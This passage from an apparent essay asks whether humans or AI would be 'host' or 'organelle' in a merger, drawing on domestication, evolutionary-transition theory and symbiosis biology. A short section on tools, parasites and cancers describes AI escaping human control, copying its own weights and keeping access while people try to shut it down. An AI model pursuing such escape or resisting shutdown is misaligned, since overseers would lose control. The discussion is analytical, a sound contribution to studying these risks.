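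Licklider's model of symbiosis was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva lives and feeds inside the fig's ovary, so the tree is the host, yet the tree can't reproduce without the wasp. A partner that controls the other's reproduction, as a breeder does, therefore need not be the host.

### Farmers and wheat

A farmer decides which wheat plants leave descendants, but nobody would call the farmer wheat's host. Wheat grows outside the farmer's body, and its seed is stored between seasons. Farmers' children aren't born with wheat, and when a farmer dies, somebody else can sow the same seed. Farmers and wheat have affected each other's evolution, but they don't form units that compete with other farmer-wheat units.

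One species can both breed and host another. *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) defines domestication as a relationship that benefits both species, in which one controls the other's fitness to gain resources or services. By this definition, insects can domesticate other species. Leafcutter ants, for instance, grow fungus in their nests and eat it, and a young queen carries a piece of the fungus when she leaves to found a new colony.

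The comparison with ants suggests that the host claim is better made about human society than about any one person. People keep AI in data centres and supply it with electricity and repairs, much as ants keep fungus in a nest. But human societies, unlike ant colonies, don't produce daughter societies, so society could house AI without passing it on to a next generation.

In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues define a domestic population as one that can't sustain itself outside an environment that humans have made. If this definition can be extended to software, AI easily qualifies, since it needs power grids and chip factories. But the definition doesn't mention control, so AI could remain domestic in this sense after people had lost any say over which versions spread. The definition therefore supports the claim that AI depends on humans,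 but it doesn't settle whether humans direct AI.

### Did the crops domesticate the farmers?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that wheat, rice and potatoes "domesticated Homo sapiens, rather than vice versa", as Salon (2022) reports. If he is right, breeders may have less control than they seem to. The archaeologist Ian Hodder makes a related case and calls the relationship an "entanglement". According to Scientific American, early farmers kept choosing wheat with a mutation they liked, until domesticated wheat could no longer reproduce without human help. Farming then fed larger populations, but sowing and harvesting were so demanding that they required still more labour.

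Boudry and Friederich consider the same kind of reversal with dogs, though they don't discuss Harari. One could describe cocker spaniel genes as manipulating breeders into copying them by producing irresistibly cute animals. Boudry and Friederich find this description unnecessary, because the breeders' preferences already explain the dogs' floppy ears.

That reply works well for modern wheat but less well for its origins. According to Encyclopedia.pub's summary, the anthropologist David Rindos held that domestication began when people scattered and protected wild plants, before organised farming. Purugganan complains that most definitions of domestication focus on human intentions and so understate unconscious selection. If early farmers weren't consciously breeding wheat, their preferences explain less of what happened, and it makes more sense to ask what the plants gained.

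Still, Harari's claim that wheat domesticated humans goes too far if he means it literally. People came to depend on their crops, but they could choose which plants to sow, and the crops had no such control over human reproduction. Purugganan's definition of domestication depends on one species controlling the other's fitness, so he questions whether humans are themselves domesticated.

Unlike wheat, AI could advise its breeders on what to breed next. If developers routinely followed that advice, they would still formally control the copying, but AI would supply the criteria for what to copy. Licklider gave people the task of setting criteria, and the domestication argument holds only if they keep doing so.

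The domestication model supports the claim that humans direct AI, as long as people choose which AI systems multiply and on what grounds. Under this model, however, humans neither contain AI nor reproduce together with it. The relationship also isn't permanent, because domesticated animals can go feral, whereas no mitochondrion has ever returned to living on its own. Nor is it a merger, since people can still switch from wheat to barley after some ten thousand years of farming.

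## The argument that neither role fits

On the third view, humans and AI have not formed a whole in which either could be host or organelle, because a person and a chatbot do not have offspring together, any more than a farmer and a field of wheat do. It is therefore too early to ask which role humans play. The biologists who have raised this kind of doubt most forcefully were writing about human societies, so it is not immediately clear how much of it applies to AI.

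### Parts of what whole?

A mitochondrion is part of the cell, not just something living inside it, because it reaches the next generation only when the cell divides. The nucleus's lineage counts as the host partly because its division carries the mitochondrion along. If no larger unit reproduces, neither "host" nor "organelle" applies.

The objection doesn't cover every use of the words. A dog is the host of its tapeworm even though the two don't reproduce as a unit. But AI doesn't live inside people the way a tapeworm lives inside a dog. The objection also leaves open who directs whom, since one party can direct another without merging with it.

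Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, accepts that people now depend on one another more than ever, because no small group could recreate modern technology and institutions alone. But a society whose members can't leave still doesn't produce daughter societies. Humans and AI could likewise become inseparable without becoming a unit that reproduces.

### How closely would a child's pair resemble its parents'?

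Under Rainey's inheritance rule, human-AI pairs would reproduce, and the question is how well they would pass on their traits. In one of his examples, an AI helps its owner manage diabetes. Suppose doctors score each pair on how steady the person's blood sugar stays. The score is the sum of a human part, which reflects the person's body and habits, and an AI part, which reflects how well the AI does its job. Suppose also that the two parts are uncorrelated, so people with healthier bodies don't tend to have better AI.

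Let Vh be the variance of the human part, a measure of how widely people differ in it, and let Va be the variance of the AI part. The heritability h² is the fraction of the parents' advantage in the human part that their children inherit, on average. The quantity t is the corresponding fraction for the AI, so it measures how closely a child's AI resembles the parents' AI. For the pair as a whole, the fraction of the parents' advantage that reappears in their children is:

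(h²Vh + tVa) / (Vh + Va)

Suppose, for illustration, that h² is 0.4 and the two variances are equal. If parents score 10 points above average, about 5 of those points will come from the human part and 5 from the AI. Their children inherit 40% of the human advantage, or 2 points. If the children's AI is unrelated to their parents' AI (t = 0), they keep only those 2 points, and the resemblance is 0.2. If their AI preserves 90% of the parents' AI advantage (t = 0.9), they keep another 4.5 points, and the resemblance is 0.65.

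In this example, humans without AI would have a resemblance of 0.4. So AI that children don't inherit makes the pair a worse candidate for selection than the human alone, because it adds differences that disappear in the next generation. The pair passes on its traits better than the human alone only if t is greater than h².

If everyone uses the same model, Va is zero and the resemblance returns to 0.4. Selection then acts only on human differences, although the shared model might change which of those differences matter. A chatbot that serves millions of people from one set of weights comes close to this case, apart from whatever it stores about each user.

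The two parts might be correlated in practice. If rich parents buy better AI and leave their children money, the children will also buy better AI, and their pairs will resemble their parents' pairs even though no AI passed between them. Anyone who measured only the overall resemblance could wrongly attribute it to inherited AI.

A high t also wouldn't by itself tie the AI's success to its owner's children. While the owner raised two children, a company could copy the same diabetes AI for a million strangers. Selection among families would then have very little effect on which AI spread.

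### Models change faster than generations

For t to be close to 0.9, something in the AI has to last until the child can use it. *Ancient DNA reveals a family ossuary and long-distance migration*, an archaeological study, cites a survey in which mothers' average age at childbirth was 27.3 years in industrialised nations and 25.6 among hunter-gatherers.

AI models turn over much faster than human generations. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one index, and OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks. At that pace, about 200 models would take the lead in the 27 years between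 a mother's birth and her child's.

This comparison exaggerates how often people change their AI, since most don't switch whenever a new model becomes the best. Companies also replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name, so a user may not notice the change. Still, a parent's model is unlikely to be worth copying by the time a child grows up.

A family's medical history, stored preferences and past conversations could outlast a model by moving to the next one. Rainey's rule allows for this, because he counts accumulated information among the things a child's AI could inherit. But the inherited part would then be more like a family diary than a bacterium with its own line of descent.

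### Four reasons for doubting a human transition

If pairs of one person and one AI don't last long enough to evolve as units, larger groups might. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) gives four reasons to doubt that human societies have become evolutionary individuals in the way that ant colonies have. He stops short of saying that they haven't, and he admits that his judgements are impressionistic. He also doesn't consider AI or a transition that is still under way, and some of his reasons apply to AI better than others.

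Selection can act on a group only if the group is distinct, and McShea thinks this requires its parts to be more closely connected to each other than to anything outside. Chocolates that melt into each other, for example, are no longer separate chocolates. People belong at once to families, employers, clubs and nations whose boundaries cut across one another, so each group's members have many connections outside it and none of these groups is clearly distinct.

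This applies strongly to AI. Many people use several AI systems, and each system serves many people, so a person and a chatbot are hardly a distinct pair. A person and a device that adapted only to them would be more distinct, as would a firm and an AI it kept to itself. A single worldwide system would have no outside connections to blur its boundaries, but selection could not act on it because it would have no rivals.

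McShea says a thing can succeed under natural selection by lasting longer, growing faster or leaving more offspring. An aspen that spreads across a hillside by sending up new stems succeeds by growing. He credits complex adaptations to reproduction, because selection acts on many variants at once in a population of offspring, but on changes to a single growing thing more or less one after another. Human societies occasionally split, but most of their success comes from lasting and spreading.

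A chatbot that wins more users is also growing rather than reproducing, and a worldwide AI that updates itself would mainly be persisting. So the objection fits today's AI well. But it could also be the easiest objection to overcome, because software is easy to copy. If Rainey's firms with copyable AI existed, each could produce many daughter firms in a few years.

Some researchers dispute McShea's view of societies, too. In a simulation in *The transition from animal to human culture* (Andersson and Czárán, 2023), communities that are better at extracting resources grow, take territory from weaker neighbours and eventually split. The institutions that made them successful tend to survive the split and so spread. The simulation shows how selection among societies could work if they divide this way, but not how often real societies did.

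Nejad Kourki agrees with McShea and considers this objection the most important of the four. One could reply that a cohesive group needn't reproduce to count as a higher-level individual. Nejad Kourki answers that the theory needs reproduction to explain how a new individual accumulates adaptations, so a looser version would use the same terms without explaining this accumulation. The same answer applies to anyone who calls humans and AI one individual merely because they work closely together.

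**Reversible jobs.** A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, and many ants have bodies suited to the caste they are born into. Human jobs are much less permanent, and McShea notes that the occasional fireman becomes a piano player. People can also take back tasks they have given to AI, at least while somebody still knows how to do them.

This objection is harder to apply to unlike partners, though. Cells in a body start out alike, so differences between them are a sign that selection has shaped the whole body. Humans and AI were different from the start, so a division of labour between them is poor evidence for or against a merger.

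McShea also reports Carl Simpson's model of why colonies benefit from having a few specialised reproducers. A new colony that starts from a large sample of the old one will probably include some defective members, whereas one that starts from a few reliable reproducers will usually avoid them. Human societies have no such specialists, but in an AI-run firm the file that stores the AI could serve a similar purpose, because people could check it once and then copy it exactly. If so, the AI would be like the firm's eggs and sperm, and the staff would be more like the cells that build a body and die with it.

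Cells in animals and plants generally have fewer internal parts than free-living single-celled organisms, because the body does much of their work for them. Similarly, mitochondria lost genes, and some worker insects have no ovaries. McShea finds no comparable loss in humans. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but he doesn't think the evidence is conclusive. People are also still physically able to survive alone in the wild.

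Nothing suggests that AI has caused such a loss either. Someone who stops learning to navigate has lost a skill, but their children are born just as able to learn it. The test doesn't work in the other direction, because AI never lived independently and so had no capacity for independent life to lose. Mitochondria lost genes over a long merger, but AI's inability to build its own computers is evidence only that people designed it to run on theirs.

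McShea allows that human societies might have become individuals by a very different route from other species, in which case his reasons might not apply. But he asks whether biologists should then use the same words for both. The question also applies to AI. If a human-AI composite formed through software updates and company policy, calling its parts "host" and "organelle" could wrongly suggest that it resembles a cell.

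### Could selection work without reproduction?

The argument so far assumes that natural selection requires reproduction, which some researchers reject. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, replace heredity with what they call memory. Memory in this sense is a property of a whole population. It is how stable the mix of variants remains over time, whatever keeps it stable.

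Simulations tested the idea with two types of unit, A and B. Neither type reproduces, because the environment produces both. At regular intervals an extinction removes every unit. But an A unit changes the environment so that it is more likely to produce A units in future, and this change survives the extinction.

In one run, the environment initially produced B units twice as fast as A units, and only A units could change their surroundings. With unlimited resources, A units made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. In another run, B units lasted twice as long as A units, and the two types settled at similar numbers when A units were twice as good at changing their surroundings. When Papale and colleagues doubled this ability again, A units took over.

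They then linked 100 small environments in a grid and let only one of them produce A units at the start. At each extinction, every unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. A units dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced B units after 35.

Papale and colleagues expect the theory to apply widely, including to culture, and it might also apply to AI. When a company retires a model, the text the model wrote, the software people built around it and the habits its users formed remain, and all of these could make the next model more like the old one. Ways of combining people with AI could therefore spread by selection, even if no combination ever had offspring.

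This is a serious challenge to the claim that selection can't act on today's composites, but it does less to restore the roles of host and organelle. In the simulations, the environment makes every unit and neither type carries the other into the next generation, so nothing corresponds to a cell dividing with its mitochondria inside. The simulations also add no new variants, so they show how the proportions of existing types could change, but not how selection without reproduction could build something as intricate as a cell. Papale and colleagues acknowledge that explaining new traits would require further modelling. A single worldwide AI would also still have no competitors.

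### Where else the comparison with the cell fails

As Rainey recognises, people made AI, whereas neither microbe made the other. He still thinks a merger is possible, but the difference affects whether the words "host" and "organelle" apply, because a symbiosis requires two kinds of organism. Language is also a human product, and nobody calls people its hosts except figuratively.

In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026) draws a different conclusion from AI's human origins. He writes that human culture "gestated" AI, since language models learned from books, websites, discussion forums and jokes, but he still casts AI as the nucleus and humans as the mitochondria. He means this as a metaphor for how culture evolves. He also suspects that some future in which humans lose their central place is unavoidable, but he leaves the argument for that stronger claim out of the essay.

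Describing the merger as cultural avoids the problem that human-AI pairs don't reproduce, because ideas and practices can spread whether or not the people who hold them have children together. But this works only if the ideas and practices evolve instead of the pairs. Some researchers similarly treat groups of cultural traditions as evolutionary individuals, and Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like an organism. By the same reasoning, Rao's comparison may describe a change in how culture works without identifying a new individual that has people as parts.

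The number of partners also differs. Mitochondria live inside particular cells and die with them. When a chatbot's user dies, the model goes on serving everybody else. The chatbot gains almost nothing from any one user's survival, so selection has little opportunity to bring their interests together. A personal AI that ran only on its owner's device would be closer to the cellular case in this respect.

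Unlike microbes, people can also see a merger coming. They could refuse a law that required children to inherit AI, or limit what AI may decide. Nejad Kourki describes evidence from David Graeber and David Wengrow that neighbouring societies have deliberately rejected each other's practices, and that some of the earliest cities were complex without correspondingly more central control. If Graeber and Wengrow are right, people have sometimes organised themselves in large numbers without giving up their autonomy.

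Foresight helps only if people recognise what is happening and can act on it together. Someone who refuses alone may end up worse off. If a job applicant objects to an employer's AI, for example, somebody else will probably get the job.

### Companies and states as the host

*Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article, describes the merger of humans and AI as already under way and attributes its terms to the commercial and technical decisions of "a small number of powerful individuals and organizations". Most people who use AI make none of these decisions, but people who ask whether humans would be the host usually treat humanity as one party.

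If the host is the partner that houses the other, then AI companies are better candidates than people. The companies keep the weights on their servers, pay for the electricity and run the instances. Their customers may provide money and data, but they don't house any part of the system.

Companies still fit the role of host poorly. A model's developer often rents data centres, so one company may own the weights while another houses them. A failing developer can sell its models, which would then outlive their host. Companies also don't ordinarily produce daughter companies with the same AI inside, so, like individual users, they fail the test of reproduction.

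States have more people and more lasting institutions, and some biologists already compare societies to organisms. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) considers whether society has become a higher-level individual with people as its parts. As Nejad Kourki recounts, Carmel looks for growth in size, specialisation and inseparability, and traces six transitions, from the first farming settlements to a tentative global network. He predicts that societies will exert more control over their members as the process advances.

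If Carmel is right, a society would be the whole, with people and AI as its parts, rather than one of two partners that merged. Most people could then be in a position like an organelle's even if AI never controlled anything, because other people would control them through the state. But societies don't reproduce in the way Nejad Kourki and McShea require. McShea's point about outside connections also applies to states, because families and trade cross national borders and the same AI model can serve people in rival states.

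### Tools, parasites and cancers

Some other comparisons ask less of AI than the organelle does, because they don't require a merger.

| Model | What AI would have to do | What humans would be | How well it fits today's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Help its users | Users | Well, when people could easily stop using it |
| Parasite | Benefit at people's expense | A host, but without a merger | Partly, since AI can gain information from users |
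| Transmissible cancer | Escape human control and form its own evolving lineage | The source of the lineage, and what it exploits | Poorly, as long as people control the copying |

The tool model is the simplest. Shi describes five levels of integration, from occasional use to shared memory, and counts AI as an external tool if people could remove it without reorganising how they normally think. Someone who uses AI to translate a menu could easily do this, but someone who has used it for years to plan every working day might not be able to. The tool model may therefore fit some people's AI but not others'.

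A parasite benefits at its host's expense. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes how AI might come to do this. A person can get information from the world, which takes effort, or ask a machine, which is easier but less reliable. The more the person asks the machine, the harder it becomes to deal with the world directly, so they ask it even more. Meanwhile, the machine learns about both the person and the world.

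Hu-Bolz and Stovold simulated a user, a machine and an environment, each of which could be in one of two states. In one setting, the machine became more predictable as it drew information from the user, while almost no information passed from the machine to the user. They interpret this one-way flow as parasitic.

The result depends heavily on the simulation's setup, which made the user almost insensitive to the machine, so it isn't surprising that the user learned so little from it. They also measured information, whereas a biological parasite harms its host's survival or reproduction. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with data from real users. The simulation is evidence that researchers could measure a one-way relationship, but it is weaker evidence that people are in one.

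If AI were a parasite, humans would be its host, which seems to bring back one of the two roles, but being this kind of host would not make them safe. A sheep can die of the liver flukes it hosts.

Transmissible cancers match AI's origins better, since AI also comes from the lineage it might one day exploit. But cancer cells inherit the machinery for dividing from normal cells and need only escape the body's controls. An AI model has no such machinery. To copy itself, it would need access to its own weights and to computers that could run them, and it would have to keep that access while people tried to shut it down.

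Rainey doesn't think such a lineage must stay harmful, since mutant cells in the microbe experiments ended up helping the group they had exploited. So AI that started out like a cancer might later become a partner, and the models in the table could describe different stages of one history.

### Other ways of being one individual

There are standards other than evolution for deciding whether two things have become one. The evolutionary theorist David Krakauer and colleagues proposed that an individual is a system that carries information from its past into its future. By this standard, a person and an AI could become a single individual without having offspring, and a researcher could in principle measure how far they had merged.

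Hu-Bolz and Stovold adopted this standard in their simulations. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing the state of one partner reduces uncertainty about the other. When the machine strongly influenced the user but changed slowly itself, mutual information stayed high and the whole system became more predictable. They describe the pair in this setting as a cohesive unit. But two clocks that follow the same radio signal also have high mutual information, so that measure alone doesn't show that two things have merged.

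Informational individuality can also appear among several species. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) applied information measures to Tangled Nature, a computer model in which species interact and mutate. Some groups of species sustained themselves and scored higher on these measures than any single species did. This held for a broad range of mutation rates but broke down near the rate beyond which no species remained stable. If the same is true of people and AI, very rapid changes in AI could prevent a lasting unit from forming, though nobody has shown that the model applies to them.

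Neither measure of information shows which partner is in charge. A group of species can sustain itself without a nucleus, and one partner can strongly influence the other without containing it or carrying it into the next generation.

Shi asks instead whether a person and an AI could become one thinking system. He looks for memories that last beyond a single exchange and that both partners can change and use for different purposes. He proposes testing whether a person's recollection can change the AI's record of an event, and whether what the AI retrieves measurably changes how the person later remembers or reasons about it. He also proposes testing whether the shared memory carries over from one kind of task to another, such as from conversation to planning.

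Even strong dependence on AI wouldn't meet Shi's standard without these other changes. His highest level of integration must also be subject to human goals, so an AI that took over a person's goals couldn't form a cognitive individual with them in his sense, however closely the two worked together. This makes the standard useful for designing AI that people can still overrule, but it can't be used to determine whether humans would end up as the subordinate part, because it excludes that outcome by definition.

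## Which features make one partner the host in biology

Most hosts do more than house their symbionts, and people who ask whether humans or AI would be the host usually have these other features in mind. The host might be the partner that encloses the other, controls its numbers and division, holds the heritable information, can live alone, reproduces the whole system whenever it reproduces, is hard to replace, or is a single individual with many symbionts.

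The cell around the mitochondrion has most of these features, so it can't show which ones matter. Other symbioses are more useful for that because some hosts lack several of the features, and in a few cases the enclosed partner has them.

### Enclosing the other partner

Aphids are small insects that feed on plant sap, which contains too little of some amino acids they need to build proteins. Bacteria called *Buchnera* make these amino acids. The aphid keeps the bacteria in specialised cells called bacteriocytes. *Unity Makes Strength*, a review of insect symbioses, describes this arrangement as common among insects and their bacteria. These facts are enough to identify the aphid as the host.

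You can't tell from enclosure alone how the partner got in. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, acquires its algae by eating them. It digests most, and the few that survive multiply inside it. Disease-causing bacteria invade cells instead, and the result looks much the same from outside.

Biologists can't say whether the mitochondrion's ancestor, which became the enclosed partner, started as the aggressor. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes a hypothesis in which parasites often invaded archaea, and the mitochondrion's ancestor was an invader that got trapped in its victim's internal membranes. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, also think it may have begun as a parasite, partly because its relatives include bacteria that live in other organisms' cells and cause disease.

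### Controlling the other's numbers

*Paramecium bursaria* gives the clearest evidence of how a host controls its partner. *Mitochondrial density and cell area changes in the ciliate Paramecium bursaria* (Asari and Kodama, 2026) reports that it is 100 to 150 micrometres long and can hold about 700 *Chlorella* algae. The algae use light to turn carbon dioxide into sugar. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* cites an estimate that they release 57% of the carbon to the host, which supplies nitrogen in return.

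Usually nobody can tell whether an enclosed partner would be better off free, because it no longer survives outside its host. *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (Lowe, Minter et al., 2016) studied algae and a host that can each survive alone, which made it possible to measure what each partner gained.

They first grew hosts with and without algae at several light levels, from complete darkness upwards. Some cultures had plenty of bacteria to eat and others had about a sixteenth as many. Hosts without algae grew at the same rate at every light level. In the dark, hosts with algae died faster than they divided, and in intermediate light they did no better than hosts without algae. They grew fastest in the brightest light, 5.0 times as fast as hosts without algae when food was scarce and 2.1 times as fast when it was plentiful.

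Lowe and colleagues also counted the algae in 25 hosts from each culture. The number per host was highest in dim light, lower in darkness and lowest in the brightest light. They suggest that a host keeps fewer algae in bright light because each one produces more sugar, so the host needs fewer.

Light damage probably doesn't explain the low numbers of algae inside hosts in bright light. The team took algae out of their hosts and grew them alone, in the same kind of medium and under the same lights, and these algae became steadily more abundant as the light increased.

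This second experiment also showed how the algae fared. The team multiplied the number of algae per host by the density of hosts to get the total living inside, then compared it with the total growing free. In bright light the two totals diverged sharply, because the free population rose while the enclosed one fell. The algae therefore lost most by living inside in the same light that helped their hosts most.

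Lowe and colleagues found that some algae escaped and formed small free-living populations in the host cultures, mostly in dim light, where the hosts gained nothing from having algae. They found none in bright light, where escape would have helped the algae most. They infer that hosts hold on to their algae especially tightly when the algae benefit them most.

The team then found that enclosed algae had a lower maximum photosynthetic efficiency than free ones and, at every light level, used a smaller share of the light they absorbed. Algae that are short of nutrients show the same pattern, which suggests that hosts ration nitrogen. This is an inference, because the team had no method precise enough to track nitrogen passing between the partners.

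Later work identified digestion as another means of control. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* reports that hosts continually digest some of their algae, even in the light and with other food available, and that they digest more in the dark and more when starving. Digestion could therefore explain the low algal numbers in darkness, but rationing seems a better explanation for the low numbers in bright light.

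There is also some evidence that the algae influence their host. *A Review for the Special Issue on Paramecium* describes one study in which hosts without algae turned away when the light grew brighter, while hosts with algae turned back when it grew dimmer, which often returned them to the lit area. In a second study, both kinds gathered in the light. Even if the algae do change the host's behaviour, the host benefits because it lives partly on their sugar, so the change is weak evidence that the algae are in control.

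### Does the enclosed partner gain anything?

Lowe and colleagues found no condition in which both partners benefited, and they conclude that the symbiosis lasts because the host exploits the algae. But their cultures contained no predators. In the Microbiology Society's *Friends with benefits, or exploitation*, Lowe acknowledged that algae in nature might benefit from the host's protection, and said the team hoped to test this by adding predators. Free-living algae are safer in a flask than in a pond, where paramecia themselves eat them, so the comparison probably overstates how much algae lose by living inside a host. Ten years later, Asari and Kodama still call the relationship a mutualism, in which both partners benefit.

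Keeling and McCutcheon (2017), in *Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual*, examine the assumption that organelles and nutritional symbioses, in which one partner supplies food the other can't make, are free of power struggles. They argue that the host often simply exploits its symbiont. The host's gain is easy to measure, because researchers can remove the symbiont and see what happens to the host. Researchers rarely test the symbiont without its host, and often assume that it gains from food and shelter. *Paramecium* is one of the few cases in which they have tested whether the symbiont gains.

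One of their examples is *Hodgkinia*, a bacterium that makes amino acids and vitamins for cicadas. In some cicadas it has split into two or more lineages that depend on one another and can only do the whole job together. A young cicada needs all of them, so its mother puts up to six times as many *Hodgkinia* cells into each egg as cicadas with an unsplit bacterium do. The cicada now carries more bacteria for the same nutrients. The example supports the claim that these relationships aren't harmonious, but the cicada doesn't seem to have won.

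It is harder to judge whether organelles are exploited. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a textbook chapter that cites Keeling and McCutcheon, notes that the costs and benefits of being a mitochondrion depend on the point of reference. Measured by number of copies, the bacterium's lineage has done very well, since its descendants live in nearly every animal, plant and fungal cell. But nobody knows how the lineage would have fared had it stayed free, and mitochondria can no longer be tested outside a cell. So while "exploited" may be the right word for the algae in bright light, it remains an interpretation when applied to the mitochondrion.

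### Holding the heritable information

Human mitochondrial DNA has 37 genes, while genes in the nucleus encode more than a thousand kinds of protein that the mitochondrion imports. Many biologists treat this arrangement as the defining feature of an organelle. Cavalier-Smith and Lee proposed in 1985 that an organelle, unlike an ordinary endosymbiont, relies on proteins imported from the host cell for at least some functions besides nutrition.

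Each cell of the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains one body, descended from a bacterium, that converts nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. Coale and colleagues reported in 2024 that this body imports many proteins encoded in the alga's nucleus and divides in step with the alga. They named it the nitroplast. According to *Living together*, a 2026 review, the nitroplast makes the alga the first complex cell known to fix nitrogen.

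The nitroplast is much less reduced than a mitochondrion. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* reports that it has lived with its hosts for about 91 million years and has lost its genes for photosynthesis. But it still has a full set of nitrogen-fixing genes and a genome of about 1.4 million DNA letters, compared with about 16,600 in human mitochondrial DNA. A partner can therefore become an organelle while keeping much of its own genetic information.

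A host can also control a partner without holding any of its genes. *Paramecium* restricts its algae by digesting some and probably by rationing nitrogen. According to *Taming the perils of photosynthesis by eukaryotes*, nobody has found gene transfer to the host, or import of host proteins by the algae, in symbioses of this kind. The host apparently controls the algae just by setting the conditions they live in.

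Conflict can persist even when the host holds almost all the genes. Researchers at the Sanger Institute in Britain examined mitochondrial mutations in nearly 7,900 cell samples from people of all ages up to 81, according to Naked Science's Russian-language article *Внутри человеческих клеток обнаружили скрытую эволюцию ДНК*. A human cell can contain hundreds or thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA. In blood-forming stem cells, certain mutations spread more often than chance would predict while they were in a small share of the copies, but became rarer than expected once that share passed about 20%.

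The mutant mitochondria may outcompete their neighbours and eventually harm the cell. Alternatively, a few mutant copies may help the cell adjust its metabolism, and only a large number harms it. If the first explanation is right, natural selection still favours mitochondria that harm the cell after two billion years, even though mitochondria have only 37 genes left.

### Being able to live alone

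People often expect the host to be the partner that could survive without the other. Sheep, for example, do better without liver flukes, which die without sheep. The nitrogen-fixing alga partly fits this expectation, because it can survive the loss of its nitroplast if experimenters supply nitrogen compounds. Nobody had grown the nitroplast's bacterial lineage on its own by 2021, when *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* described the partnership.

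Many other hosts can't live alone. Aphids depend on *Buchnera* bacteria, and the single-celled *Euplotes* needs *Polynucleobacter* bacteria to survive. *Euplotes* gets these bacteria from its surroundings, where related bacteria live on their own. Biologists still call *Euplotes* the host, even though the bacteria inside it come from the more independent lineage.

A host may need its symbiont without benefiting from it. In *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (2017), the cell biologist William Sullivan describes what he calls addictive symbiosis, in which the enclosed partner takes over or works its way into a basic process of the host and so creates a new need. One example is a population of amoebae that bacteria nearly wiped out. The survivors' descendants came to depend on the bacteria, although their ancestors had lived well without them.

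A bacterium might make its host dependent on it by poisoning the host. A toxin-antitoxin system produces a lasting toxin and an antidote that breaks down quickly, so a cell that loses the system runs out of antidote first and dies. Plasmids, small loops of DNA that live in bacteria, persist in this way. The single-celled *Bodo saltans* depends on a bacterium that appears to have several toxin-antitoxin systems, according to *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont*. If these systems cause the dependence, *Bodo* needs the bacterium mainly for the antidote to the bacterium's own toxins.

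Independence also does little for a partner that can't leave its host. The algae in *Paramecium* can live alone, and in bright light they would multiply faster if they did, but Lowe and colleagues found no escapees under those conditions.

### Reproducing the whole

Aphids pass *Buchnera* bacteria to their young, as cells pass on their mitochondria, but a *Buchnera* cell that divides only adds another bacterium to the same aphid. The same is normally true of the alga and its nitroplast. This difference is a better guide to which partner is the host than independence is, because it identifies the aphid as the host even though neither the aphid nor *Buchnera* can live alone.

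The host is not necessarily in charge, however. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives in the cells of many insects and passes from mothers to offspring through the egg. In some insects, embryos die if the father carries *Wolbachia* and the mother does not. If the mother carries it, her embryos survive whether or not the father does.

Suppose half the males in a population carry *Wolbachia* and all their offspring with uninfected females die. Uninfected females will lose about half their broods, and infected females will lose none this way. The bacterium can therefore spread even if it harms its carriers somewhat. The insects do all the reproducing, as hosts normally do, but the bacterium inside them affects which insects leave descendants.

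The effect is much weaker when the bacterium is rare. If only 1% of males carry it, females without it lose only 1% of their broods, and a bacterium that reduced its carriers' offspring by 2% would die out. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024) point out in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* that such a bacterium must therefore benefit its hosts in some way to start spreading. They add that researchers often assume harm to hosts without demonstrating it, and that theory predicts the embryo deaths will become less common over time. *Wolbachia* shows that a partner can influence reproduction from inside the host, but its power to do so is limited.

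Rainey worries that humans would end up subordinate in a union with AI, but in his magazine viewpoint he calls the question of who would be subservient to whom "a matter of perspective".

### Being hard to replace

The host *Euplotes* can't live without the job its bacteria do, but the particular bacteria are expendable. *Hostage situation or harmony*, a University of British Columbia news article, describes a study in which Vittorio Boscaro, Keeling and others found that *Euplotes* repeatedly takes in useful bacteria, later discards them and replaces them with fresh ones. "They're being replaced, just like you change your clothes," Keeling said.

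Insects sometimes make the same change over a much longer period. Some cicadas carry a yeast-like fungus in place of *Hodgkinia*. Replacement can rescue a host from a deteriorating partner. Bacteria that live inside insects for millions of years accumulate harmful mutations, because selection is too weak in their small populations to remove the mutations and the bacteria are too isolated to exchange genes with outside relatives. An insect species that can't replace a declining symbiont may have to live in fewer places and face a higher risk of extinction.

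No complex cell is known to have replaced its mitochondria with another kind of bacterium. Lynch and colleagues explain why such a swap would be hard. The cell moved its energy production from its outer membrane to the mitochondrion, and the mitochondrion's genes moved to the nucleus. Each partner had lost something essential, so neither could return to living independently. A new bacterium would have to supply the cell's energy and work with a nucleus adapted to the old partner.

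Hosts can be replaceable too. A parasite that moves easily from one animal to the next loses little when one dies, so it can harm each of them. A symbiont that passes only from mother to offspring dies out with its host's family line, so selection favours symbionts that don't damage their hosts too much.

### One host, many symbionts

A host is often a single partner with many symbionts, but it does not have to be. A *Paramecium* holds hundreds of algae, and a human cell can hold hundreds or thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA, but each alga that hosts a nitroplast has just one. Being the single partner can even be a disadvantage, because a population of symbionts can evolve inside the host.

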